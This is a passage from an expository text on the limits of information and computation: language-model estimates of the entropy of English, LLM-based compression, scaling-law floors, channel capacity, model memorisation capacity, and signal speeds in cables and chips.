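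Larger models have reached lower values. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.55 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3, on excerpts from a varied text collection called the Pile. These figures are below Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 but don't contradict it, because the text was different and the models could use far more than 100 preceding characters.

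Badger and Neligeorge think that accurate entropy estimates from ordinary language models would need an infeasible amount of computing, and propose a different design. One part of their model reads a whole passage, including the words still to come, and produces a short numerical summary. A second part uses the summary to predict the tokens in order. The receiver needs the summary too, so its bits count towards the total.

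After training on 33 billion tokens, Badger and Neligeorge's model had a loss of 2.30 nats per token on full-length passages, compared with 2.55 for an ordinary model. But the summary adds 0.35 nats if each of its numbers takes 8 bits, bringing the total to 2.65, slightly worse than the ordinary model. They expect their model to overtake the ordinary one after about 46 billion tokens of training. Their models have at most 250 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would beat the largest models.

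The estimate also depends on how much earlier text the model can use. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four models on tens of thousands of long web pages and measured the code length at each distance from the start. The code length was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, whereas Shannon's results had seemed to approach a plateau at about 100. As the context grew, the models predicted a growing share of the tokens with near certainty. Poetry took more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and its code length did seem to reach a plateau.

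Scheibner and colleagues checked the result without a model by counting how often each pair of characters occurs at a given separation in the raw text. They found weak statistical links between characters thousands of places apart, so the long-range structure is a property of the text.

If the decline continued forever, the entropy per character could approach zero. Wolfgang Hilberg had argued that Shannon's data fit a decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of preceding characters. Under that formula, a text four times as long would contain only twice as much information. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline at long distances. Their data cannot show where the decline ends, because 10,000 characters is only a few pages and a code length is an upper limit on the entropy.

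In one check, Scheibner and colleagues compared the average uncertainty in each model's own predictions with the code length of the real text. The two matched for three of the four models. A perfect predictor would pass this test, but so would a weather forecaster who ignored the clouds and gave the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. Scheibner and colleagues note that the match could mean the models are close to the true entropy, but that this is only one possible explanation.

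In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the entropy of text by how texts are organised. On 925 Reddit stories, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. The team then treated a story as a tree that divides into at most four parts, each part into at most four smaller parts, and so on down to single tokens, with every possible division equally likely. The entropy of such a random tree is about 2.5 nats per token.

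The best-fitting maximum number of parts was two or three for children's stories, four for the Reddit stories and six for modern poetry. Both the tree's entropy and the language model's cross-entropy rose in that order. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the tree contains nothing about vocabulary, grammar or facts, and the team used language models to divide the real texts. But the genres differ too much for any single number to be the entropy of English.

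### Language models as file compressors

These estimates leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decompress the text. Delétang and colleagues measured the effect of including it on three one-gigabyte files, containing Wikipedia text, greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. They split the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes to fit the models' short contexts, but ran the conventional programs on whole files. Those programs were gzip and LZMA2, which are general-purpose, PNG, which is for images, and FLAC, which is for sound. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original.

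| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

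Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, compressed images more than PNG and speech more than FLAC, although its developers had trained it on text. It adapted to each image or recording using only the preceding bytes. The small model could not do this and more than doubled the size of both. The paper's abstract gives somewhat better results for Chinchilla than its table does, 43.4 per cent of the original size for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, but the ranking is the same.

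Chinchilla's weights occupy 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so a one-gigabyte file compressed with Chinchilla takes up about 140 times its original size when the weights are included. At the rates in the table, a sender would need about 950 gigabytes of similar text before the compressed text and weights together took less space than LZMA2's output. Instead of the weights, the sender could transmit the training program, and both computers could train the same model from scratch on the text as it is sent. This adds little to the message but requires a large amount of computation at each end.

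Later systems improved on these results. *Lossless data compression by large models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) described a compressor called LMCompress. Its compression ratios were twice those of JPEG-XL for images, FLAC for sound and H.264 for video, and four times that of bz2 for text.

Tacconelli's Nacrith uses a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, and simple statistics that it gathers from the file as it compresses. It runs on an inexpensive graphics card. It compressed the 152,089-byte text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, a standard test file, to 17,458 bytes, or 0.918 bits per byte.

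This is far below the entropies that Tacconelli calculated from short sequences in the same file, which are 4.57 bits for a single byte, 3.42 for a byte given the previous one, and 2.49 given the previous two. Nacrith doesn't violate any bound, because each of these figures is the entropy of a simplified source in which a byte depends on at most the previous two. The book's patterns of grammar, plot and style extend much further, so the figures are only upper estimates of its entropy rate.

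Tacconelli considers it almost certain that *Alice* was in the model's training data, and a model that had memorised a text could restore it from very few bits. As a check, Tacconelli compressed a British government report published a year after the model's release to 0.723 bits per byte, and takes this as evidence that memorisation is not the main explanation for the result on *Alice*.

The report is easier to compress than *Alice*, which makes the comparison less direct. Gzip compresses the report to 2.19 bits per byte and *Alice* to 2.85. CMIX, a strong compressor that learns from each file as it compresses it, is a better standard. Nacrith's output was 44 per cent smaller than CMIX's for *Alice* and 37 per cent smaller for the report. Memorisation of *Alice* may explain part of the difference between those percentages, as may the report's greater length, which gives CMIX more to learn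 from. Nacrith kept most of its advantage on the report, which the model could not have seen.

The model takes up about 500 megabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the book. Nacrith therefore saves space only if the receiver already has the model or has a lot of text to store.

### The constant in scaling laws

Developers can also estimate the entropy floor by extrapolation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Loss here means cross-entropy on text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the fit that led to Chinchilla:

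L = 1.69 + 406/N⁰·³⁴ + 411/D⁰·²⁸,

where L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The constant, 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, so it serves as an estimate of the entropy of the text.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts its loss about a quarter of a nat above the floor, with 0.08 nats due to its limited size and 0.16 to its limited data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the published results and estimated the floor at about 1.82 nats. Their fit puts Chinchilla 0.16 nats above the floor, which reduces the apparent room for improvement by more than a third.

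Estimates of the constant are fragile because they are extrapolated from losses that all lie above it. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.25. The second gain is half the first. If the gains kept halving, the remaining ones would add up to 0.25 and the constant would be 2.00. If the third loss had been 2.27, the second gain would be 0.46 times the first, and the same method would give 2.07. An error of 0.02 in one measurement would therefore move the estimate by 0.07. The calculation also assumes that the gains keep shrinking at the same rate far beyond the largest model tested.

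The constant also depends on the training text, the set of tokens and the context length. The results of Scheibner and colleagues imply that a longer context would lower it, at least for web pages. If models of the kind tested cannot learn some pattern in the text at any size, that pattern is counted as randomness in the constant. A new design that could learn the pattern would have a lower constant.

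At four or five characters per token, 1.69 nats per token is about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character. Llama 3.1 reached 0.54 bits per byte, which is in that range, but it did so on different text and with a different set of tokens, so the comparison does not establish that Llama has reached its own floor.

### Whether the floor limits intelligence

Language models learn by reducing their prediction loss, which on new text cannot on average fall below the entropy. This limit may seem to imply that their intelligence has a ceiling and that the best models are already near it. There is some evidence that loss and intelligence are linked. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) compared 56 openly available models and found that a score based on text compression correlates with results on standard tests of ability. Some of the entropy also comes from choices that no intelligence could deduce,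 such as the name a novelist will give a minor character.

But the loss is an average over all tokens, and hard reasoning may affect very few of them. In a 10,000-token report, for example, ten tokens might be the results of difficult calculations. A model that cannot do the calculations might give each correct result a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so each would take about 10 bits to encode, compared with almost none for a model that can do them. The difference is about 100 bits, or 0.01 bits per token, in a report that compresses to perhaps 25,000 bits.

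Yuan and colleagues measured a loss of 2.518 bits per token for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 and 2.507 for its successor, Qwen2.5, whose training data had grown from 7 trillion tokens to 18 trillion. An improvement of only 0.011 bits could come from slightly better guesses at common words or from a new ability that matters for one token in a thousand. The average loss could be the same in either case, so even a small remaining gap between a model's loss and the entropy of text could reflect a great deal of hard reasoning that the model can't yet do.

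The entropy floor also does not depend on how much computation prediction requires. Suppose a text gives the product of two 1,000-digit primes and then the smaller prime. The smaller prime adds nothing to the entropy because the product determines it. But a predictor that cannot factor the product needs about 3,300 bits to encode that prime. To reach the floor for all text, a model would have to carry out every calculation and deduction whose result appears there, including many that no person could manage.

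Good prediction and good performance can also conflict. Suppose a tenth of the sums in a collection of homework are wrong. The best predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and needs an average of 0.47 bits per sum, not counting the bits needed to specify which wrong answer a pupil wrote. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999 is better at arithmetic, but it needs about 1 bit per sum because each wrong answer takes about 10 bits.

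Developers now usually follow training on text with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, such as a correct answer or a working program. The entropy of text does not limit that reward. Yuan and colleagues found that training after the text-prediction stage makes models worse at predicting plain text, and that the most elaborate reinforcement learning has the largest effect. For Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, their scores imply that the average number of bits needed to encode a token rose from 2.61 to 3.20, which would make compressed files 22 per cent longer. Developers accept this because the same training improves reasoning and the ability to follow instructions.

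A model can therefore become more capable while moving away from the entropy floor. But once it predicts a certain kind of text as well as the entropy allows, it can learn nothing more from training to predict that text. It could still lower its loss on the training text by memorising it, but Badger and Neligeorge argue that this makes its predictions of new text worse. Further progress would have to come from other text or a different training goal.

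## Limits on sending information and on learning from data

New data reaches a model over some link, such as a cable, a radio signal or a scientific instrument, and every link adds noise. Shannon proved in 1948 that noise limits how fast a link can carry data, and that below that limit errors can be made as rare as desired.

### Channel capacity

Suppose a link flips each bit with a probability of 11 per cent, independently of the others. The obvious remedy is to send every bit three times and have the receiver take the majority value. This reduces the error rate to 3.4 per cent, but it also cuts the data rate to a third. More repetition would reduce both rates further, so nearly perfect accuracy seems to require a data rate close to zero.

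Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows otherwise. Every link has a capacity, C. At any rate below C, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the user likes, and at any rate above C no code can. For this link,

C = 1 − H(0.11) = 0.5 bits per transmitted bit,

where H(0.11) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 11 per cent of the time.

The reason resembles the argument about typical sequences in compression. In a block of 1,000 bits, the link almost always flips about 110, and there are about 2⁵⁰⁰ typical patterns of flips. Each codeword can therefore arrive as any of about 2⁵⁰⁰ strings. Since only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings exist, the receiver can reliably tell apart at most about 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords, and a choice among 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords conveys 500 bits. Shannon proved that randomly chosen codewords come close to this maximum when the blocks are long.

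Radio and electrical signals vary continuously. Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, derived their capacity in bits per second:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth, here meaning the range of frequencies in hertz, S is the average power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. With 1 megahertz of bandwidth and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 1,000,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 10 million bits per second.

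Shannon's proof is geometrical. He treated a signal that lasts T seconds, which has 2BT independent values, as a point in a space of 2BT dimensions. Noise moves the point by about √(2BTN), which puts the received signal near the surface of a small sphere. All the received signals lie within a large sphere of radius √(2BT(S + N)). The number of small spheres that fit inside without overlapping is at most the ratio of the volumes, (1 + S/N)ᴮᵀ. Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the formula.

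Extra signal power raises capacity only slightly because of the logarithm in the formula. Doubling the power in the example adds only 1 million bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth instead raises the capacity to 17.9 million bits per second, even though it lets in twice as much noise. Because noise grows with bandwidth, even unlimited bandwidth would give only 1.44 billion bits per second at the original power.

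In 1949 simple systems needed about six times the power of an ideal code, but modern codes need only slightly more than the ideal. *Channel Coding*, a history of the field by Daniel Costello and David Forney, describes low-density parity-check codes, in which many small groups of bits must each contain an even number of ones. The receiver compares these checks repeatedly until it has found the errors. In a simulation with blocks of 10 million bits, one such code needed less than 1 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum and left about one bit in a million wrong.

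Shorter blocks are less efficient. *An Improved Sphere-Packing Bound for Finite-Length Codes on Symmetric Memoryless Channels* lists practical codes that need 16 to 55 per cent more power than the minimum. As in compression, longer blocks cause longer delays, and the delay grows without limit as a code approaches capacity.

A link's capacity and a message's entropy together determine how fast the message can be sent. *Real-Time Text Transmission via LLM-Based Entropy Coding over Fixed-Rate Channels* (Kunde, Chamberland and colleagues, 2026) simulated sending books at 20 characters per second, roughly reading speed. Compressed with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the text averaged 1.47 bits per character, or 29 bits per second. With the larger Llama 3.2, it averaged 0.91 bits per character, or 18 bits per second. A link that carries 25 bits per second could therefore keep up with the text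 if Llama compressed it, but would fall steadily behind with GPT-2.

### Glass fibre and quantum signals

Shannon's formula assumes that the noise does not depend on the signal. This assumption fails in optical fibre at high power, because intense light changes the refractive index of the glass (the Kerr effect). Each signal then distorts itself and signals at other wavelengths. In a common approximation, the distortion grows with the cube of the power, so doubling the power of every signal multiplies the distortion by eight. Beyond a certain point, adding power reduces the amount of data a conventional system can carry. *Spectral Efficiency Expression for the Non-Linear Schrödinger Channel* (2025) notes that the ultimate capacity of fibre is still unknown.

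Unlike noise, distortion is in principle reversible. *Fiber Nonlinearity Mitigation in Coherent Optical Systems* (Civelli, Cellini and colleagues, 2025) reviews a method that simulates the light's journey backwards in many short steps. This takes a lot of calculation, and it cannot correct distortion caused by neighbouring signals that the receiver does not detect. Another method is to send only sequences of symbols that suffer less distortion. On a simulated 3,000-kilometre link, this added 0.09 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth with a practical way of choosing the sequences, and 0.13 with an ideal one that needs much more computing. A fibre's data rate thus depends partly on how much computing its operators can use.

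Quantum signals have a limit of their own. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in either of two states or in any of infinitely many combinations of them. A sender could therefore prepare a state that takes a million bits to describe, but the receiver could not recover the description. In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that no measurement can yield more information than

χ = S(ρ) − Σ pₓ S(ρₓ),

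where S is the quantum version of entropy, ρₓ is a state that the sender uses with probability pₓ, and ρ is the average of these states. It follows that n qubits can carry at most n ordinary bits, as the lecture notes *Quantum Information Theory* (2023) explain.

For example, a sender might encode 0 as a vertically polarised photon and 1 as a photon polarised at 45 degrees. No measurement can reliably tell these states apart. The best measurement of a single photon gives 0.40 bits on average, while Holevo's bound is 0.60 bits. According to *The separability versus entanglement problem*, a sender and receiver can approach the bound by using long strings of states with a suitable code. If they already share entangled particles, the sender can convey 2 bits by sending one qubit, but the receiver then measures two qubits, so the bound still holds.

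### Experiments as noisy channels

An experiment is also a channel from the world to the person or machine that learns from it. Identifying one of 10¹² equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ 10¹² = 39.9 bits. A yes-or-no experiment yields at most 1 bit, so the learner needs at least 40 experiments, and 40 are enough only if each splits the remaining hypotheses almost exactly in half.

If each answer is wrong 11 per cent of the time, it yields at most 0.5 bits, and the learner needs at least about 80 experiments on average to be nearly certain. A learner who instead asks each of 40 questions 13 times and takes the majority answer needs 520 experiments to get all 40 right with 99 per cent confidence. To come close to 80, the learner must choose questions whose answers can be checked against one another, like the bits of a good error-correcting code.

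A learner with too little information must sometimes be wrong, and Robert Fano, who taught Huffman at MIT, found how often. Let X be the true hypothesis out of M possibilities, Y the data, and e the probability that the learner's guess is wrong. Fano's inequality is

H(X|Y) ≤ H(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the learner sees Y. To derive it, imagine a helper who knows the truth and corrects the learner. Indicating whether the guess is right takes H(e) bits on average. When the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, identifying the truth takes at most log₂(M − 1) more. By the entropy bound, these corrections cannot take fewer bits than the remaining uncertainty.

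After 60 of the noisy experiments, for example, the learner has at most 30 of the 39.9 bits, so it must be wrong at least 22 per cent of the time, however well it reasons.

Further analysis cannot supply the missing bits. The mutual information I(X;W) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about W. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data that someone has collected about it, and Y anything calculated from X alone. The data-processing inequality is

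I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Processing data cannot add information about where it came from. If two number plates would produce the same pixels in a blurred photograph, no software can tell from the photograph which one the car had. A program can still draw a sharp plate, but the extra detail comes from data about other plates.

### How much a model's weights can store

A learner must also have enough memory to store what it learns. A 16-bit weight can store at most 16 bits of information, and in practice it stores far less.

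*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small language models could memorise by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the strings had no patterns, a trained model could encode them in fewer than 704 bits each only if it had memorised part of them. As the number of strings grew, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings.

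Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average measured capacity only from 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83. The true capacities may be higher, since training does not necessarily find the best possible parameter values.

Other measurements show that the number of bits stored per parameter varies with the model's design, its training and the kind of data. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that appeared 1,000 times in training. Rounding the finished weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of models and found only about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that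 developers train on top of a finished model, although short training runs may have lowered this figure.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the link between a model's size and its factual knowledge to estimate how many parameters it has when its developer keeps the number secret. Such estimates need checking against models of known size, because measured capacities range from 0.8 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

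Even the highest of these capacities is tiny compared with the training data. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, while a token of ordinary text carries 2 or 3 bits. It can memorise very little of the text, so most of what it learns must be patterns that apply to many passages. Morris and colleagues observed a shift from memorising text to learning such patterns in small models trained on web pages. The models memorised small collections, and their predictions of new text began to improve only when the collection exceeded their capacity.

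### How little data a very capable learner needs

Trillions of tokens are far more than any person reads in a lifetime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in the 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that a better learner could manage with much less data.

The story is set in a world where geniuses of Einstein's calibre are a thousand times more common. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over seven weeks they spell out a message of 4,194,304 bits. The message is a picture from another universe, and the next one arrives ten years later. By then, scientists have worked out that the first picture shows objects in five dimensions. By the third picture, they have a good theory of how the objects move. The senders think far more slowly and never suspect how much their audience has learned.

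Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was nowhere near "making efficient use of sensory data". He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But he claims that people are extremely far from the ideal learner, which would consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, give simpler programs more weight, and update on each bit.

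Counting bits does not refute the claim about the apple, because a few webcam frames contain many times more bits than a program expressing general relativity would need, if 10,000 bits are enough for one. But most of the bits in the frames describe the apple's colour, the lighting and the background. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between the frames and the law of gravity, which could be close to zero however many pixels the camera has.

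A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this objection in detail in 2023. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, but the argument is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video the apples fall side by side, which a constant downward force would explain without any attraction between masses. The evidence that favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and a slight bending of starlight near the Sun, neither of which is visible in a video of an apple. titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, then revealed that software containing neither theory of gravity had generated both.

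This is a strong case against *confirming* general relativity from a few frames, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration. One of titotal's alternative explanations, that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, is close to the idea that led Einstein to the theory. The history of Mercury's drift also supports Yudkowsky's broader point. Astronomers had known about the drift since 1859, but nobody explained it correctly until 1915, because the explanation required more thought rather than more data.

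*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes a different objection, that even if the frames did imply the law of gravity, finding it might take too much computation. For example, an intercepted encrypted message may be consistent with only one key, yet no known method can find that key in any reasonable time. Finding the shortest route through 200 cities is a weaker example. A map determines the answer, and trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe, but cleverer methods have solved particular maps with tens of thousands of cities.

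The essay adds that an intelligent system avoids most of this work by reusing what it already knows, which it must have learned earlier or received from a designer. A mind that was both superintelligent and completely ignorant would then be impossible. Real AI systems are in a much better position than the one with the webcam, because they have already learned physics from text. To choose among a trillion theories it already knows, a system needs only 40 well-chosen bits, but it may have to build special equipment to get them.

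### Learning without new observations

Some models improve without new data from outside. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Developers also train language models on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated. Both practices seem to conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the games and the text are computed from information the developers already had.

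*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains the apparent conflict by pointing out that classical information theory ignores the computation a learner has to do. For a learner with unlimited computing power, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so a record of games adds nothing. A real learner cannot work out all those moves from the rules, but it can learn some of them from the games.

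Their definition puts a time limit on the learner. Among all the programs P that can run within a time T, take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average length of the data X when the program's probabilities are used to encode it. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to such a learner. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to plot a model's loss during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. A long, steady fall means that the model has absorbed a lot of structure.

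A pseudorandom generator shows how much the limit on a learner's computing time matters. It might stretch a secret 256-bit number into a million bits that look like coin tosses. For a learner with unlimited time, who could try every secret number, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy. If the generator is secure, a learner with realistic computing power can do no better than treat the output as nearly a million random bits. The calculation has then created apparent randomness but no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

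Calculation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A simple rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The team applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result was indistinguishable from random for them. Under rule 54 their loss kept falling throughout training, and they learned a great deal of structure. The three rules are about equally short and need the same amount of computing, so the value of synthetic data depends heavily on which calculation produces it.

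The order of the data also affects what models learn. Models given the moves of a chess game first could easily predict the final position. When they were given the final position first and had to predict the moves, their loss was higher but they learned more structure, at least with enough computing power. Finzi and colleagues suggest that useful synthetic data should come from calculations that are hard to reverse.

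The structure a learner finds in data with high epiplexity may not help with a particular task. Self-play works well in chess partly because the rules determine who has won, so the program always gets a correct score. Computer programs with reliable tests offer the same advantage, as do mathematical proofs that a machine can check. The data-processing inequality still applies to facts that do not follow from what the learner already has. Playing more chess could never reveal the mass of the Earth or the side effects of a new drug. A learner would need measurements to find them, however much computing power it had.

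## How fast signals travel in chips, cables and fibre

Channel capacity limits how many bits a link can deliver per second. The time the first bit takes to arrive depends instead on the link's length and the signal's speed, which cannot exceed the speed of light in vacuum, c (299,792 kilometres per second).

### Why no message outruns light

Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) assumes that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that all of them measure the same speed for light in vacuum. Each observer therefore finds that a moving clock runs slow, so a faster-than-light message could arrive before it was sent.

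Suppose a spaceship leaves Earth at 80 per cent of the speed of light, when the clocks on both read zero. Each side finds that the other's clock runs at 60 per cent of the normal rate. When Earth's clock reads ten hours, someone there sends the crew a question with an imaginary device that delivers messages instantly. The ship's clock reads six hours when the question arrives, and the crew replies at once with a similar device. For the crew, Earth is moving, so Earth's clock then reads only 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 hours. The reply therefore reaches Earth 6.4 hours before the question was sent, and the person there could decide not to send it.

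A device that sent signals only slightly faster than light would lead to the same contradiction if the ship moved faster. The speed limit therefore depends on relativity, which has passed every experimental test so far, and on the assumption that effects cannot come before their causes.

Quantum entanglement may look like a way round this. Two entangled photons can give matching results when people measure them far apart at the same moment. Imagine that London and New York each receive one photon of such a pair and pass it through a polarising filter. If θ is the angle between the two filters, both photons get through with probability ½ cos²θ, and only New York's does with probability ½ sin²θ. New York's photon therefore gets through with a total probability of

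½ cos²θ + ½ sin²θ = ½,

whatever the angle. Turning the filter in London changes nothing that New York can observe. The link between the results shows up only when the two cities compare their records, which they have to send by ordinary means.

The peak of a light pulse can also travel faster than c without carrying information faster than c. The peak moves at the group velocity, which can exceed c in a material that amplifies the front of the pulse and weakens the back. In 2000 Lijun Wang and colleagues sent a pulse through caesium gas and saw its peak leave the gas before the incoming peak had entered. The early part of a smooth pulse already determines when its peak will come, so the peak adds no new information. The front of an abrupt change, such as when someone switches on a lamp, carries new information and never travels faster than c.

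### The speed of a signal in a cable

When someone closes a switch at one end of a cable, the change in voltage travels as an electromagnetic wave. The two conductors guide the wave, but most of its energy is in the insulator between them, so the insulator sets its speed.

To calculate it, let L and C be the inductance and capacitance of each metre of cable. They measure how much magnetic field a current creates and how much charge the cable holds per volt. A wave with voltage V and current I, moving at v metres per second, reaches v metres of new cable every second. The current must supply the charge for that length, so I = CVv. The voltage must build up the magnetic field there, so V = LIv. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling VI gives

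v = 1/√(LC).

A coaxial cable has a central wire of radius a inside a tubular conductor of radius b, for which

L = (μ₀/2π) ln(b/a) and C = 2πε₀εᵣ / ln(b/a).

Here μ₀ and ε₀ are the magnetic and electric constants of empty space, whose product is 1/c². The relative permittivity, εᵣ, measures how much the insulator increases the charge held per volt. The logarithms cancel when L is multiplied by C, so the cable's dimensions do not matter:

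v = c/√εᵣ.

Solid polyethylene, a common insulator, has a relative permittivity of about 2.25. The square root is 1.5, so signals in a cable insulated with it travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Engineers call this fraction the velocity factor. Foaming the plastic replaces some of it with gas, which raises the velocity factor. For light in glass, the square root of the relative permittivity is the refractive index, so light travels at its vacuum speed divided by that index.

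The table gives typical velocity factors. Each delay has the same value in nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per metre as in microseconds (millionths of a second) per kilometre.

| Medium | Velocity factor | Delay (ns per metre or µs per km) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 1 | 3.34 |
| Air | 0.9997 | 3.34 |
| Hollow-core fibre | 0.997 | 3.35 |
| Coaxial cable, mostly air inside | 0.93 | 3.59 |
| Coaxial cable, foamed polyethylene | 0.77 to 0.86 | 3.9 to 4.3 |
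| Solid glass fibre | 0.68 | 4.90 |
| Coaxial cable, solid polyethylene | 0.66 | 5.05 |
| Twisted-pair network cable | 0.59 to 0.79 | 4.2 to 5.7 |
| Track on a circuit board | 0.5 | 6.6 |

The electrons in a wire move far more slowly than the signal. In a copper wire carrying one ampere per square millimetre, they drift at about 0.07 millimetres per second and take nearly four hours to travel a metre. The signal arrives much sooner because electrons fill the whole wire, and those at the far end start moving as soon as the electromagnetic wave reaches them.

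Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond in a vacuum. A 3-gigahertz processor completes three cycles in that time, so light travels 10 centimetres per cycle, and a signal on a circuit board travels about 5.

A signal takes at least 18.6 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to travel the 5,570 kilometres from London to New York in a vacuum, and at least 27.3 milliseconds in solid fibre.

### Why wires inside chips are slower

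The formula for cables assumes that the conductors have little resistance. Long undersea telegraph cables had too much for it to apply, and in the 1850s signals sent through them arrived late and smeared out. In 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out that voltage spreads along such a cable as heat spreads along a metal bar, and that the delay grows with the square of the length. The Atlantic Telegraph Company's electrical adviser rejected the theory and recommended high voltages, and the company's 1858 cable failed within weeks.

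The wires inside chips obey Thomson's law because they are extremely thin and so have a high resistance. Let R and C now be the resistance and capacitance per millimetre. A wire x millimetres long has a total resistance of Rx, and its capacitance can hold a charge of Cx per volt. Charge for the far end has to pass through all the resistance and charge for the near end through almost none, so the average is about half. The delay is roughly

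½ × Rx × Cx = ½RCx².

If each millimetre of a wire has a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, the delay is 0.1 nanoseconds over 1 millimetre but 10 nanoseconds over 10 millimetres, which is 30 cycles of a 3-gigahertz clock. Light in vacuum would travel 10 millimetres in 0.033 nanoseconds.

Designers shorten the delay by dividing a long wire into sections with repeaters, small amplifiers that restore the signal to full strength. If there are k sections and each repeater adds a delay t, the total is

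RCx²/(2k) + kt.

More repeaters reduce the first term and increase the second. The total delay is shortest when k = x√(RC/2t), which gives x√(2RCt). The delay then grows in proportion to the wire's length instead of its square. With repeaters that take 0.02 nanoseconds each, the 10-millimetre wire is fastest when divided into about 22 sections, and a signal crosses it in 0.9 nanoseconds. This is 11 times faster than without repeaters, but still only about 4 per cent of the speed of light. The repeaters also use power and space on the chip.

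Shrinking a chip's wires increases signal delay over a given distance, because halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre and leaves its capacitance per millimetre roughly unchanged. Designers therefore reserve the thicker wires in a chip's upper layers for long connections, and place circuits that communicate often close together. This delay is mostly an engineering limit, since the speed of light would allow a signal to cross a chip more than ten times faster.

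### How hollow-core fibre guides light through air

In long-distance cables, signals travel slower than light in a vacuum mostly because of the material they pass through. A standard optical fibre has a glass core inside a glass cladding with a lower refractive index. Light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects completely and stays in the core. Light would travel faster through an air core, but air has a lower refractive index than any glass, so this kind of reflection could not hold the light in.

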